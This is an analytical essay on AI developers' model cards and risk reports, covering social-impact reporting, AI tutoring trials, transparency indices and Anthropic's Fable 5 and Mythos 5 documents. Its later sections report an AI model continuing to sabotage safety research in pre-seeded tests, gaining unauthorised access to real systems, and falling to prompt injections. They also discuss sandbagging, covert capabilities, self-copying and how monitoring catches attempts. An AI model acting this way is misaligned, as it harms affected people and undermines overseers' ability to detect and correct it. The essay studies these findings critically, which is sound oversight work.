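| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance | 35% | 386 |
| Environmental cost | 41% | 154 |
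| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Financial cost | 46% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 8% | 0 |

First-party reporting averaged 0.77 and third-party reporting 2.64. The first-party average covers all types of developers and includes what they published about their own models after release. Universities also averaged 0.77, but only across the release reports for eight academic models. On release reports alone, companies and non-profits each averaged 0.56 and government developers 0.36. Weighting these group averages by the number of models in each group gives an average of about 0.56 for all 186 release reports.

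The gap between developers and outsiders comes partly from how Reuel and colleagues scored them. A release report gets a zero for every impact it leaves out, while a third-party study of bias is scored on bias and gets no zero for ignoring energy. About two-thirds of the release scores are zeros. Without them, the release reports average about 1.7, so omitted topics account for more than half of their gap with the third-party average. Developers still gave less detail than outsiders on the topics they did cover, but most of the third-party sources were peer-reviewed papers, which have to explain their methods.

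Outsiders can do little to fill some of the gaps. Anyone with access to a model can test it for bias, but only the developer knows how many people labelled its data, in which countries and for what pay. Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) mentioned this labour even vaguely, and Reuel and colleagues found no third-party evaluations of it.

Reporting on the environment has also declined. According to the study's quarterly figures, release reports averaged about 1.7 on environmental cost in 2022 and 0.2 in the first nine months of 2025. The average score for reporting on bias fell less over the same periods, from about 0.9 to 0.6, and in the study's last quarter it was 1.1, above the 2022 level. New developers who never reported much could explain some of the decline, since the 2022 figures cover only 17 models. But Reuel and colleagues compared successive releases from the same companies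 and found declines there too. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models and only vaguely for its most recent one, and reports from Google and Anthropic showed similar declines. Anthropic's nine release reports all scored 0 on environmental cost, and the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published eleven months after the search ended, still has no heading on energy.

### The reasons developers give

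Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people about these results, five from companies, two from non-profits, and three from universities and a civil-society group. One company employee said that developers often run such evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that, in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay". Another interviewee thought companies left out environmental figures because they did not want to look bad.

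An academic explained that sensitive content gets more attention because firms already treat toxic output as a risk to their reputation, while bias and unequal performance are harder to fit into how they manage risk. A company employee added that offensive content is easier to define and measure, at least within one culture.

Some of the obstacles are practical. Interviewees mentioned a lack of staff and the time it takes to design a good evaluation. Even a developer willing to report its emissions may struggle to calculate them, because they depend on the local power supply and some cloud providers won't disclose where their machines are.

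Reuel and colleagues distinguish reporting gaps caused by difficulty from those caused by low priority. They attribute the gap in environmental reporting to low priority, which is convincing because developers used to do it. They attribute the gap in labour reporting to difficulty, citing a lack of reliable methods, which is less persuasive. Measuring the psychological effects of moderation work is hard, but a company needs no new method to publish what it or its contractors pay. Solaiman and colleagues had already pointed to several published standards for this kind of work.

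The interviews can suggest motives but can't show how common they are, because the researchers found participants through their own contacts and nine of the ten were in North America or Britain. A more important limit is that the scores measure how much a report discloses, not how good the evaluation was. A developer could earn a 3 by fully describing a poor bias test, perhaps one that includes only men and women. A low average is good evidence that readers lack information, but it doesn't show that the models are more harmful than others.

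### AI tutors in different settings

A perfect score on all seven impacts would still leave out most of what happens when people use a model. Education is a good example because researchers can assign some classes to use AI and later give all the classes the same test. Several such experiments had conflicting results in 2026.

The most encouraging field study came from Sierra Leone. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes. Half the classes used a tutoring feature in Google's Gemini for two of their four weekly lessons over eight weeks. The teacher set the goals for each lesson, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Teachers in the other classes received the same training but taught as usual, without Gemini.

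Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Google and Fab AI equate this gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of normal progress in low- and middle-income countries. But the 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, so by the same conversion the true gain could be anywhere from a couple of months to about three years. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) notes that the analysis covered 1,423 of the enrolled pupils, so almost a fifth were missing.

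Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained more than weaker pupils. The published estimate implies a benefit of roughly 0.45 standard deviations for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average, but only about 0.06 for one who started one standard deviation below. A tutor could therefore raise average scores and widen the gap between pupils, even if a bias test found no unfair treatment.

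This result would be hard to put in any one model's card, because Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro about six weeks into the trial and the teachers wrote the lessons themselves. Although the researchers were evaluating Google's own product, they stress that the intervention was "not a technological fix" and that the teachers' work was as essential as the AI.

In Tennessee, an AI tutor made much less difference. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 middle schools for two years. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy, a website for practising mathematics, during daily sessions for pupils who had fallen behind. The site came with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. The other grades had their usual sessions, often with practice software that had no AI tutor.

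The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Earlier research on Khan Academy without the AI tutor, Khanmigo, had found similar gains per hour of practice, so the practice alone could explain the whole result. Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days. Pupils seldom used it after a mistake, and only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

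In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, who founded the organisation that makes the tutor, emphasises a gain of 0.14 standard deviations over the lower main estimate. The 0.14 figure is the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. It is reasonable to use it for pupils who stay in the programme, since the main estimate includes those who left as they improved. But it still measures the practice and the tutor together, so it is no stronger evidence that the AI helped.

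These two trials do not show that Gemini is a better tutor than the model behind Khanmigo. The pupils in Sierra Leone used Gemini in teacher-led lessons, while those in Tennessee had to decide to ask Khanmigo for help. The comparison groups also differed, and an AI tutor has more room to improve on ordinary lessons in a country short of qualified teachers than on sessions where many pupils already use good practice software.

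*Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes a trial that comes closer to isolating the AI's effect. More than 6,000 pupils in one Tennessee district used the same practice platform, some with AI help and some without. Those with AI help worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but were more accurate on the questions they reached. Here too, a developer could present the result as better accuracy or as less practice, depending on the measure chosen.

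University students learned more in classes that used AI tools their instructors had designed. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports an improvement of 0.32 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59). The trial measured learning mainly with supervised paper exams, where students could not use AI, so the higher scores reflect what they could do on their own.

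An experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), which Oreopoulos and Low describe, is the clearest evidence that the product matters as much as the model. High-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam without it. A version that only gave tutor-style guidance avoided this harm. A capability benchmark would have shown that GPT-4 could solve the problems, but not that unrestricted access would hurt students' exam performance.

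The choice of model can matter as well. *StudentBench* (2026) compared 13 AI tutors with human tutors for the GRE, an entrance test for graduate school, and found equivalent gains overall. Differences among the AI tutors depended on the subject and on how much students already knew. Among the students strongest in mathematics, the average gain was highest with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the differences between tutors were small enough to be due to chance. Some groups had only 12 students, so a ranking for any particular kind of learner is unreliable.

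### Effects that take time

Weidinger and colleagues point out that some effects may appear only after long or frequent use, so researchers have to follow people over time to detect them. One possible example is loneliness, which might show up between conversations with a chatbot rather than during them.

Persuasion raises a similar problem. Suppose a chatbot that openly argues for a policy shifts people's views a lot in one conversation. Nobody could infer from that how far the same chatbot would shift them by quietly favouring the policy over two months of ordinary use. The covert effect might be smaller, because the subject would rarely come up, or larger, because people would not know to be wary.

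Anthropic called the result of the influence test in the Mythos 5.1 card inconclusive, partly because the people to be persuaded were simulated. Using real participants would remove that problem, but Anthropic would still face the same choice between testing one concentrated attempt to persuade and testing weeks of normal conversation.

### Whether a release report should cover effects in use

Some researchers think developers should mostly leave these effects to others. Weidinger and colleagues give a model's developers the main responsibility for testing its capabilities, and companies that build products on it the main responsibility for studying how people interact with it. They think governments and other third parties are often best placed to study systemic effects, because they have public data, specialist knowledge and a duty to consider the long term. Reuel and colleagues left such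 effects out of their study because developers of general models often lack the necessary knowledge of schools, hospitals or other settings where the models are used.

Field trials are also slow compared with model releases. The Tennessee trial took two school years, and even the eight-week trial in Sierra Leone outlasted a single version of Gemini. Anthropic announced the successors to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 about ten weeks after the date on those models' card. If a company had to run a field trial before every release, the result would often describe a model it had already replaced. But a company required only to write something about jobs or education could fill a page with possibilities and no evidence. Reuel and colleagues warn that publicising gaps in reporting might encourage this kind of superficial compliance.

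Those who take the opposing view point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also make the products, so they know how people use their chatbots, which outsiders often can't find out. Weidinger and colleagues accept that one company may then be responsible for evaluating both capability and human interaction. They also argue that evaluating wider effects doesn't have to wait until after release. A developer can run short experiments on how people respond to a model, release it in stages, or look at what happened with a similar technology. This early evidence is less accurate, but it is available while the company can still change its plans.

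Evaluation results published late can be of little use to someone choosing a model. Reuel and colleagues found that developers' later reports tended to be more thorough than their release reports, but fairness results for GPT-3.5 came a year and a half after its release, by which time many organisations had built products on it.

The case for a wide report is strongest for facts that only a developer has, such as energy use, labour conditions and costs. These do not require a forecast about society, and a company can publish them on the day of release. Experiments on human interaction are also feasible for a few important uses, as *StudentBench* shows for tutoring, provided the report describes the product and the people in the test. For effects on whole schools or electorates, a developer can cite existing trials in the release report and explain how the new model or product differs, but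 has no basis for drawing its own conclusions.

Outsiders need to do some of this work even when the developer could do it. Weidinger and colleagues want the people who test a model for public assurance to be separate from those who build it, because developers tend to improve whatever score they keep seeing. A company also has an interest in which trials it publishes. Independent researchers can test a tutor or a chatbot once it is on sale, but they need to know which version people used and when it changed.

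A developer could add later findings to its original report. Google already revises its model cards after publication, so it could add the Sierra Leone results to the cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro, with a note that the trial can't separate the two models' effects from each other or from the effect of the teachers' lessons.

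## What surveys of the reports have found

Adding later findings to a system card would make it more useful but also longer, and few people finish these documents as it is. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) tried to fit the most useful parts of such reports onto trading cards for the newsletter Free Systems. The 22 model and system cards they collected total about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, more than two hours' reading, and Anthropic's were the longest. (That average must exclude the shorter model cards, since 22 documents of that length would total 675,000 words.) Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long. A blogger who reviewed it in detail in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* skipped parts of it.

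Campsie and colleagues found the cards hard to compare because they serve different purposes. This difficulty makes the cards' length a bigger problem. Some consist mostly of capability benchmarks, while others give more room to safety tests or the decision to release. The number of measurements ranges from a handful to dozens. Companies also replace saturated benchmarks with harder ones, which interrupts comparisons with older models.

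Companies that report the same benchmark may have run it differently. Anthropic's Fable 5 card gives scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line programming, of 88.0% for Mythos 5 with a general-purpose scaffold and 83.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's own software. With the general-purpose scaffold, GPT-5.5 scored 81% when the benchmark's maintainers ran it and 83% when Anthropic did. Mythos 5 is ahead of GPT-5.5 on all three scores, but Claude Opus 4.8, at 82.7%, is ahead only if GPT-5.5's score is the maintainers' 81%.

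### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known survey of disclosure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores companies on what they make public, wherever they publish it. Researchers at Stanford and other universities check for 100 pieces of information about how a company builds a model, how the model works or how people use it. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes the first round, in 2023, when the highest scores among ten companies ranged from 47 to 54. The average was 37. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that the average rose to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the latest round.

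Part of that fall may come from changes in the index. The researchers revised the indicators for 2025 and scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. In a longer article of the same name, Stanford HAI reports that xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The average for the other 11 companies is still only about 45, so those two low scores don't explain most of the drop. The new indicators might explain more of it.

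*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also covers five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for large AI developers, all of which ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did better. On the "upstream" indicators, which cover inputs to a model such as training data, four such companies earned about five times as many points on average as the other nine, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Business customers may be more likely to ask for this information before they buy.

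The scores are weak evidence about the reports published in 2026, because the latest round covered earlier models. These included Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Campsie and colleagues note that xAI has since published its first extensive model card, for Grok 4.6, so its score of 14 is probably out of date.

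A company can publish a long card and still score low on the index. Anthropic, for example, could add a hundred pages of behaviour tests to a card without disclosing anything more about its training data, energy use or data workers. Stanford HAI found that all 13 companies shared little or nothing about their models' environmental or social impact, which agrees with the survey of social-impact reporting by Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues. Both the index and the survey measure how much companies disclose, not how good the work is.

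### Safety wording in open-weight model cards

Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and run it on their own machines. The developer usually can't monitor what people do with it or take it back, so the model card may be the only safety information that comes with the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and about three-quarters of the models had some safety-specific content.

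The researchers searched the cards for safety keywords based on a US government list of AI risks. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. A computer also grouped the cards by the similarity of their text, and several groups matched particular developers. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts. The amount of safety wording therefore seems to depend mainly on a company's documentation habits, and a card without it is not evidence that the model is safer.

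A keyword count can't distinguish a serious evaluation from a disclaimer. "May generate harmful content" counts as safety wording, though it doesn't describe how anyone tested the model or what went wrong. Chae and colleagues criticise such statements and also found that cards rarely disclose which other models helped to train the one described. If a small company trains a model on the answers of a larger one, the new model may inherit the larger model's refusal habits or blind spots. Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" that would cover which models a model was derived from, how its developer shaped its behaviour, and how it performed in specified safety tests.

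Only 21% of the models had an acceptable-use policy. About 61% had permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0, that grant broad rights to use and modify the models. Chae and colleagues argue that a separate list of forbidden uses conflicts with such a licence and may have no legal force.

### Checking one analysis against the card

The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, studied a single report in depth. It compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but didn't test the models. The main complaints in its summary, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, are that outsiders can't reproduce several of the best benchmark results and that Anthropic reported declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

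The first complaint is largely right. Many of the headline scores belong to Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. Anthropic acknowledges in the card that nobody can reproduce its results on the longest version of one test through the public service, because the problems exceed the length limit. But outsiders could check some scores using Fable 5, which has the same underlying model and scored 80% on a hard programming benchmark where Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. Other organisations also ran a few of the tests, including one on research-level physics. Simula found similar problems in OpenAI's and Google's cards, and rated Anthropic's better on comparisons with competitors and on disclosing contamination.

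Simula's most alarming claim is that Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research. The figure comes from AISI, which tested the model as an AI research agent and let Anthropic publish its conclusions. Mythos 5 never compromised the research in runs that began normally. The sevenfold difference appeared in runs where AISI had written the opening steps so that the model appeared to be sabotaging the work already. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

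The "seven times" figure is therefore correct for Mythos Preview, but only when sabotage is already under way, a condition Simula's summary omits. AISI still called the increase noteworthy, since a model could, for example, misunderstand what a user wants, get partway into something harmful, and then need to stop. AISI was unsure how much the result implied about real use.

This case supports the complaint about framing. Anthropic left the 14% figure out of its executive summary. In a longer list of key findings, it wrote that the model more readily continues such actions, but that Anthropic did not find this "fully novel or actively dangerous". The figure appears about thirty pages later. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described the level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8.

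Prompt injection is an even clearer case. The executive summary describes Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to its two predecessors and mentions its record result on an outside benchmark. But in Anthropic's test of browser agents, hidden instructions succeeded in 6.5% of attempts against Mythos 5 with the safeguards then in use, compared with 2.0% for Mythos Preview and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. These figures appear in the body of the card but not in the summary. Anthropic then developed new safeguards that stopped every attack in the test, and said it planned to deploy them.

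Simula's criticism is less fair on conversations about suicide and self-harm, because Anthropic mentions the decline in the executive summary. In longer conversations, Fable 5 responded appropriately 58% of the time, compared with 70% for Mythos Preview. The margins of error are about 14 points, so chance could explain the difference, but Anthropic's experts also judged Fable 5 slightly weaker. With the instructions that Anthropic adds on its website, Fable 5's figure rose to 96%. Companies that build products on the model have to add similar protections themselves.

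The summary is sometimes less reassuring than the rest of the card. Anthropic calls the risk from misaligned models "low" in the summary but "very low" in a later section. The inconsistency matters because, three months later, Anthropic presented a move from "very low" to "low" as a meaningful change in its assessment.

Simula also objected to a hidden safeguard. Anthropic had disclosed in the original card that Fable 5 would be less effective when asked to help develop advanced language models, and that users would not be told when this happened. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics argued that a tool should either do a task or refuse openly. A hidden limit also undermines outside testing, since a researcher could test the weakened model and mistake the result for its full ability.

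Anthropic soon reversed the decision. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's statement to WIRED that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic recorded the change in the card's changelog on 11 June, two days after the date on the card. Its website and apps now send such requests to an Opus model and notify the user. Simula published its summary while a US export-control order had closed both models, but the summary describes only the original safeguard.

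### What the law requires

A summary that omits a figure may mislead readers without breaking a disclosure law, because the figure appears elsewhere in the document. The table separates what developers must disclose from how they must do the work behind those disclosures.

| Rules | Disclosure | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (for models that pose systemic risk) | A report to the EU's AI Office on the model, its risks, its evaluations and its safeguards. The developer publishes a summary if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks | Evaluations must be rigorous and use state-of-the-art methods, usually with independent outside evaluators |
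| California's SB 53 | Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new frontier model, including its intended uses, and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk | No minimum standard for tests. Companies must follow their own frameworks and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
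| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Companies with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Mainly a disclosure law |

The EU code is voluntary. Companies sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which applies to them regardless. Chae and colleagues point out that both the EU and California use the amount of computation in training to decide which models their frontier rules cover. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ operations and California's is 10²⁶, so the rules miss many of the smaller open-weight models that people download.

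The EU code sets the strictest standard for evaluations, but companies send the full reports to a regulator. Outsiders may see only a summary, which would make it hard to check whether the evaluations met the standard. California requires companies to publish more but lets them choose their own tests. Its report also focuses more on catastrophic risk than on everyday social impact, so a company could comply without publishing anything about bias or electricity use.

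### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common record for test results that a computer can assemble from published material. Developers don't have to fill in another form, a requirement that the researchers think is one reason earlier documentation schemes failed to spread. The system covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It is more elaborate than the short "evaluation card" that Jo and Wilson want evaluators to write about what a score means.

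The system traces each score through five levels. The middle column below shows the researchers' own example, based on the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. As an illustration, the last column puts AISI's result for Mythos 5 into the same form.

| Level | GPT-5 on MATH | Mythos 5 in AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Family of related tests | MATH | Sabotage of AI safety research |
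| Composite, if the result belongs to a larger collection | Artificial Analysis | None |
| Benchmark | MATH-500 | AISI's research-agent scenarios |
| Split, or part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics | Runs in which sabotage was already under way |
| Metric | Accuracy | Share in which the model actively continued |
| Score | 0.994 | 14% |

The entry for GPT-5 shows that the score comes from one part of one version of MATH. The entry for Mythos 5 includes the condition that Simula left out. Without it, a reader who saw "research sabotage, 14%" could easily think the model starts sabotaging work in one in seven runs.

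Each entry also has four signals, which show whether the published settings are enough to repeat the test, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the result, and whether scores differed between setups or testers. Researchers see exactly which settings are missing, while policymakers see a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

Reuel and colleagues applied the system to existing results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of these settings and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Different organisations had reported the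 same metric in 181 groups of results, and in 94 of these groups their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold.

These numbers describe what reached the database, which may be less than developers published. In the Fable 5 card, for instance, Anthropic gives its standard setup (maximum effort, default sampling settings and an average over five trials) in a note under the results table. An automated system can miss settings that appear only in the text of a long PDF. The figure for developers therefore shows that readers can't rely on finding settings next to the score, even if developers disclose them elsewhere.

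Like the Transparency Index, the system measures documentation rather than quality, and it works best for benchmarks with a fixed scoring rule. An account of how a model deleted someone's files, or an expert's impression that its answers are too flattering, does not clearly fit any of the five levels.

### Shared tests and tests built for one model

Standard descriptions are easier to defend than standard tests. The Fable 5 card gives an example of what a developer would lose by relying on shared tests alone. On Gray Swan's shared benchmark for prompt injection, attackers given 100 attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time against Mythos 5, the best result Anthropic had seen. Anthropic's models had been close to the best possible score for several releases. The company kept reporting the benchmark because it had found no good replacement that allowed fair comparisons between companies.

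The much worse results missing from the executive summary came from Anthropic's browser test, which the company updates with stronger attacks as its models improve. Anthropic used the test to find a weakness that the shared benchmark had not revealed, and fixed it, at least for those attacks. But Anthropic reports browser results only for its own models, so customers can't use them to tell whether Fable 5 is safer than a rival's agent.

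A developer can still compare its own models by running older ones through each new test, as Anthropic did here. Only the results for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 showed that 6.5% was a step backwards. To compare companies, someone else has to run the same test on all their models. Meridian Labs and AISI did this with Petri, the open-source auditing tool, using the same 173 scenarios for each model and averaging scores from judges made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Mythos 5 was among the best on nearly every measure. The audit had no real tools or transcripts to work from, so its simulations were less realistic than Anthropic's own. Petri's scenarios are also public, and developers could train on them, so whoever runs the comparison will need to write new ones and retest the older models.

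## From a list of findings to a judgement of risk

Better comparisons between companies would show which of two models ignores explicit limits more often, but not whether either is safe enough to use. A catalogue of behaviours doesn't give an overall level of risk, because the importance of each finding depends on the harm being considered. For example, Mythos 5.1 was found to be more honest about unfinished work, but also ready to accept unverified claims of authorisation. The second finding matters a good deal to a customer who lets the model manage a database. But assessors would have to explain why either finding matters to the risk that a model might quietly undermine Anthropic's safety research.

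To judge risk from a list of findings, a developer has to say which findings bear on which harm, how they combine, and what would overturn the conclusion. Builders of nuclear plants and railways do this in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. A risk report has a similar structure, but it ends with an estimate of how much risk a developer's models pose, and that estimate could be high.

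Anthropic tried out the format in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for requirements that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy might later impose. They judged the risk from Anthropic's summer 2025 models to be very low but not negligible. Full reports followed in February and August 2026. The argument about sabotage in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) started with reasons to expect little trouble, such as experience with earlier models and the incentives in training, before turning to behaviour tests.

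### The argument about misalignment

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and covers the models the company had on 15 July. The two main ones are Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model that Anthropic used only internally. The report deals with three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic leaves job losses and everyday misinformation to other publications.

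The misalignment section covers the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation uses it to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making serious harm more likely later. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. A model might hold back effort on safety research, or actively sabotage it. It might plant flaws in code or in training data to help future models. It might copy itself to outside computers, or keep running unnoticed on Anthropic's own. It might also undermine research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

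Anthropic then separates misalignment it already knows about from misalignment it may have missed, and divides the unknown kind into pervasive (present in most situations) and context-dependent (present only in some). In simplified form, the expected harm from each kind is

p × h × u

where p is the chance that the misalignment exists, h is the harm it would do if nothing stopped it, and u is the chance that safeguards fail to stop it. The table shows how Anthropic's claims fill in these quantities.

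| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists (p) | Harm if nothing stopped it (h) | Chance that safeguards fail (u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No estimate | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when combined with h (Claim 4) | Low when combined with p (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

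Two more claims cover what the table leaves out. Claim 7 is that the list of eight pathways is good enough, and Claim 8 is that there is little risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model. The support for Claim 7 is mostly that Anthropic thought hard about the question and found no other pathways. This is difficult to check, though stronger support would also be difficult to find.

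Most cells in the table depend on Claim 1, although it fills none of them itself. This claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to test and monitor them. If it is true, finding no sabotage is good evidence that there is little to find, but if it is false, the behaviour tests, the monitoring and the clean record of earlier models all become less informative.

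Multiplying small numbers can hide this kind of dependence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of hidden misalignment is 1% and that safeguards would miss it 30% of the time, for a combined chance of 0.3%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that Claim 1 is wrong and the model can hide what it does, in which case the two figures are 5% and 80%, or 4% combined. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.67%, which is more than double the first answer, and most of it comes from the case where Claim 1 is wrong.

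Claim 2 relies most on the behaviour catalogue. Anthropic has seen its models overstep, but it interprets nearly all of these cases as excessive effort to finish a task, with no sign of a hidden aim. It admits that deliberate underperformance is inherently hard to detect. It also says it had not yet reviewed the transcripts from the UK AI Security Institute's testing accident with Mythos 5.

For Claim 3, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, Anthropic gives four reasons:

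1. Earlier Claude models, trained in similar ways, showed nothing of the sort.
2. When researchers trained models to be misaligned on purpose, the results weren't subtle.
3. The training of the current models is somewhat unlikely to have produced the problem.
4. The alignment assessment, which includes the automated audits, makes the problem unlikely.

Only the fourth reason comes directly from tests of the current models. Each reason alone supports at most "unlikely", so the judgement of "very unlikely" depends on combining them. That would be sound if they were independent, but the first and fourth both depend on the assumption that a misaligned model would have shown noticeable signs of it. Anthropic also says it is less confident in the second reason because of the Hugging Face break-in, which involved OpenAI's agents.

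The reasoning for Claim 4 is similar but weaker, since a fault that appears only in rare situations is easier to miss. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many things right in a row to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't good enough to do so. This argument relies on the models' limited capability, so it gets weaker as models improve.

Claim 5 is about safeguards, and its main part is a chain. A misaligned model would probably try more than once, many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic is watching, the monitoring would catch at least one, and staff would step in. If monitoring catches a share d of attempts and there are n independent attempts, the chance of catching at least one is

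1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If d is 20%, the chance of detection is 20% for a single attempt and 89% over ten. Repetition therefore makes slow sabotage much easier to detect, but it helps very little against a single irreversible act, such as a model copying itself elsewhere. Anthropic argues for those cases separately. The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, so it overstates the chance of detection if the monitoring is likely to miss all ten for the same reason.

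Anthropic lists four limitations. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. They might recognise tests more often than it believes. And some context-dependent misalignment might be both harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The first and third would make all the findings look better than they should. The first has already become more pressing. Eighteen days after the report came out, the card for Mythos 5.1 described that model as among the best Anthropic had tested at finishing a covert side task unnoticed.

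The company also published Claude's review of the argument. An objection could be worth considering on its merits, but Claude's approval can't count for much when the question is whether to trust Claude.

Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic several times concedes a version of his objections without changing its conclusions. He also finds it odd that cyber risks are not among the core dangers. The omission looks even odder given what led Anthropic to change its rating.

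### From "very low" to "low"

In February Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low", although it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents involving its own models.

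Those incidents happened in tests that other organisations had built or were running. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases. An outside partner had misconfigured its test environment and left it connected to the internet. The accident at the AI Security Institute became public five days later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and that these affected real people and organisations.

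Anthropic attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in earlier system cards, so they were already in the catalogue. The incidents changed the sense of how much they matter. In the table's terms, p was already high for these faults, and the incidents gave evidence about h. A rate measured in a simulation gives little evidence about h, because the simulated actions don't hurt anyone.

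Changing the rating while standing by the argument can be reasonable. Someone who sees an event happen after their reasoning made it look unlikely has grounds to trust that reasoning less, even if they can't find the faulty step. But the change also shows that the catalogue had little influence on the rating by itself, since a handful of real events changed the rating when earlier tests recording the same tendencies had not.

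People at Anthropic did not all interpret the events the same way at first either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later walked back the letter, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled this better. If the letter's interpretation were right, there would have been little reason to change the rating.

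The incidents were also harder to find than Claim 5 might suggest. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the first three by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while collecting material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. Opus 4.6 was the main subject of the February report, which Anthropic wrote without knowing that an early version of the model had already broken into a real system.

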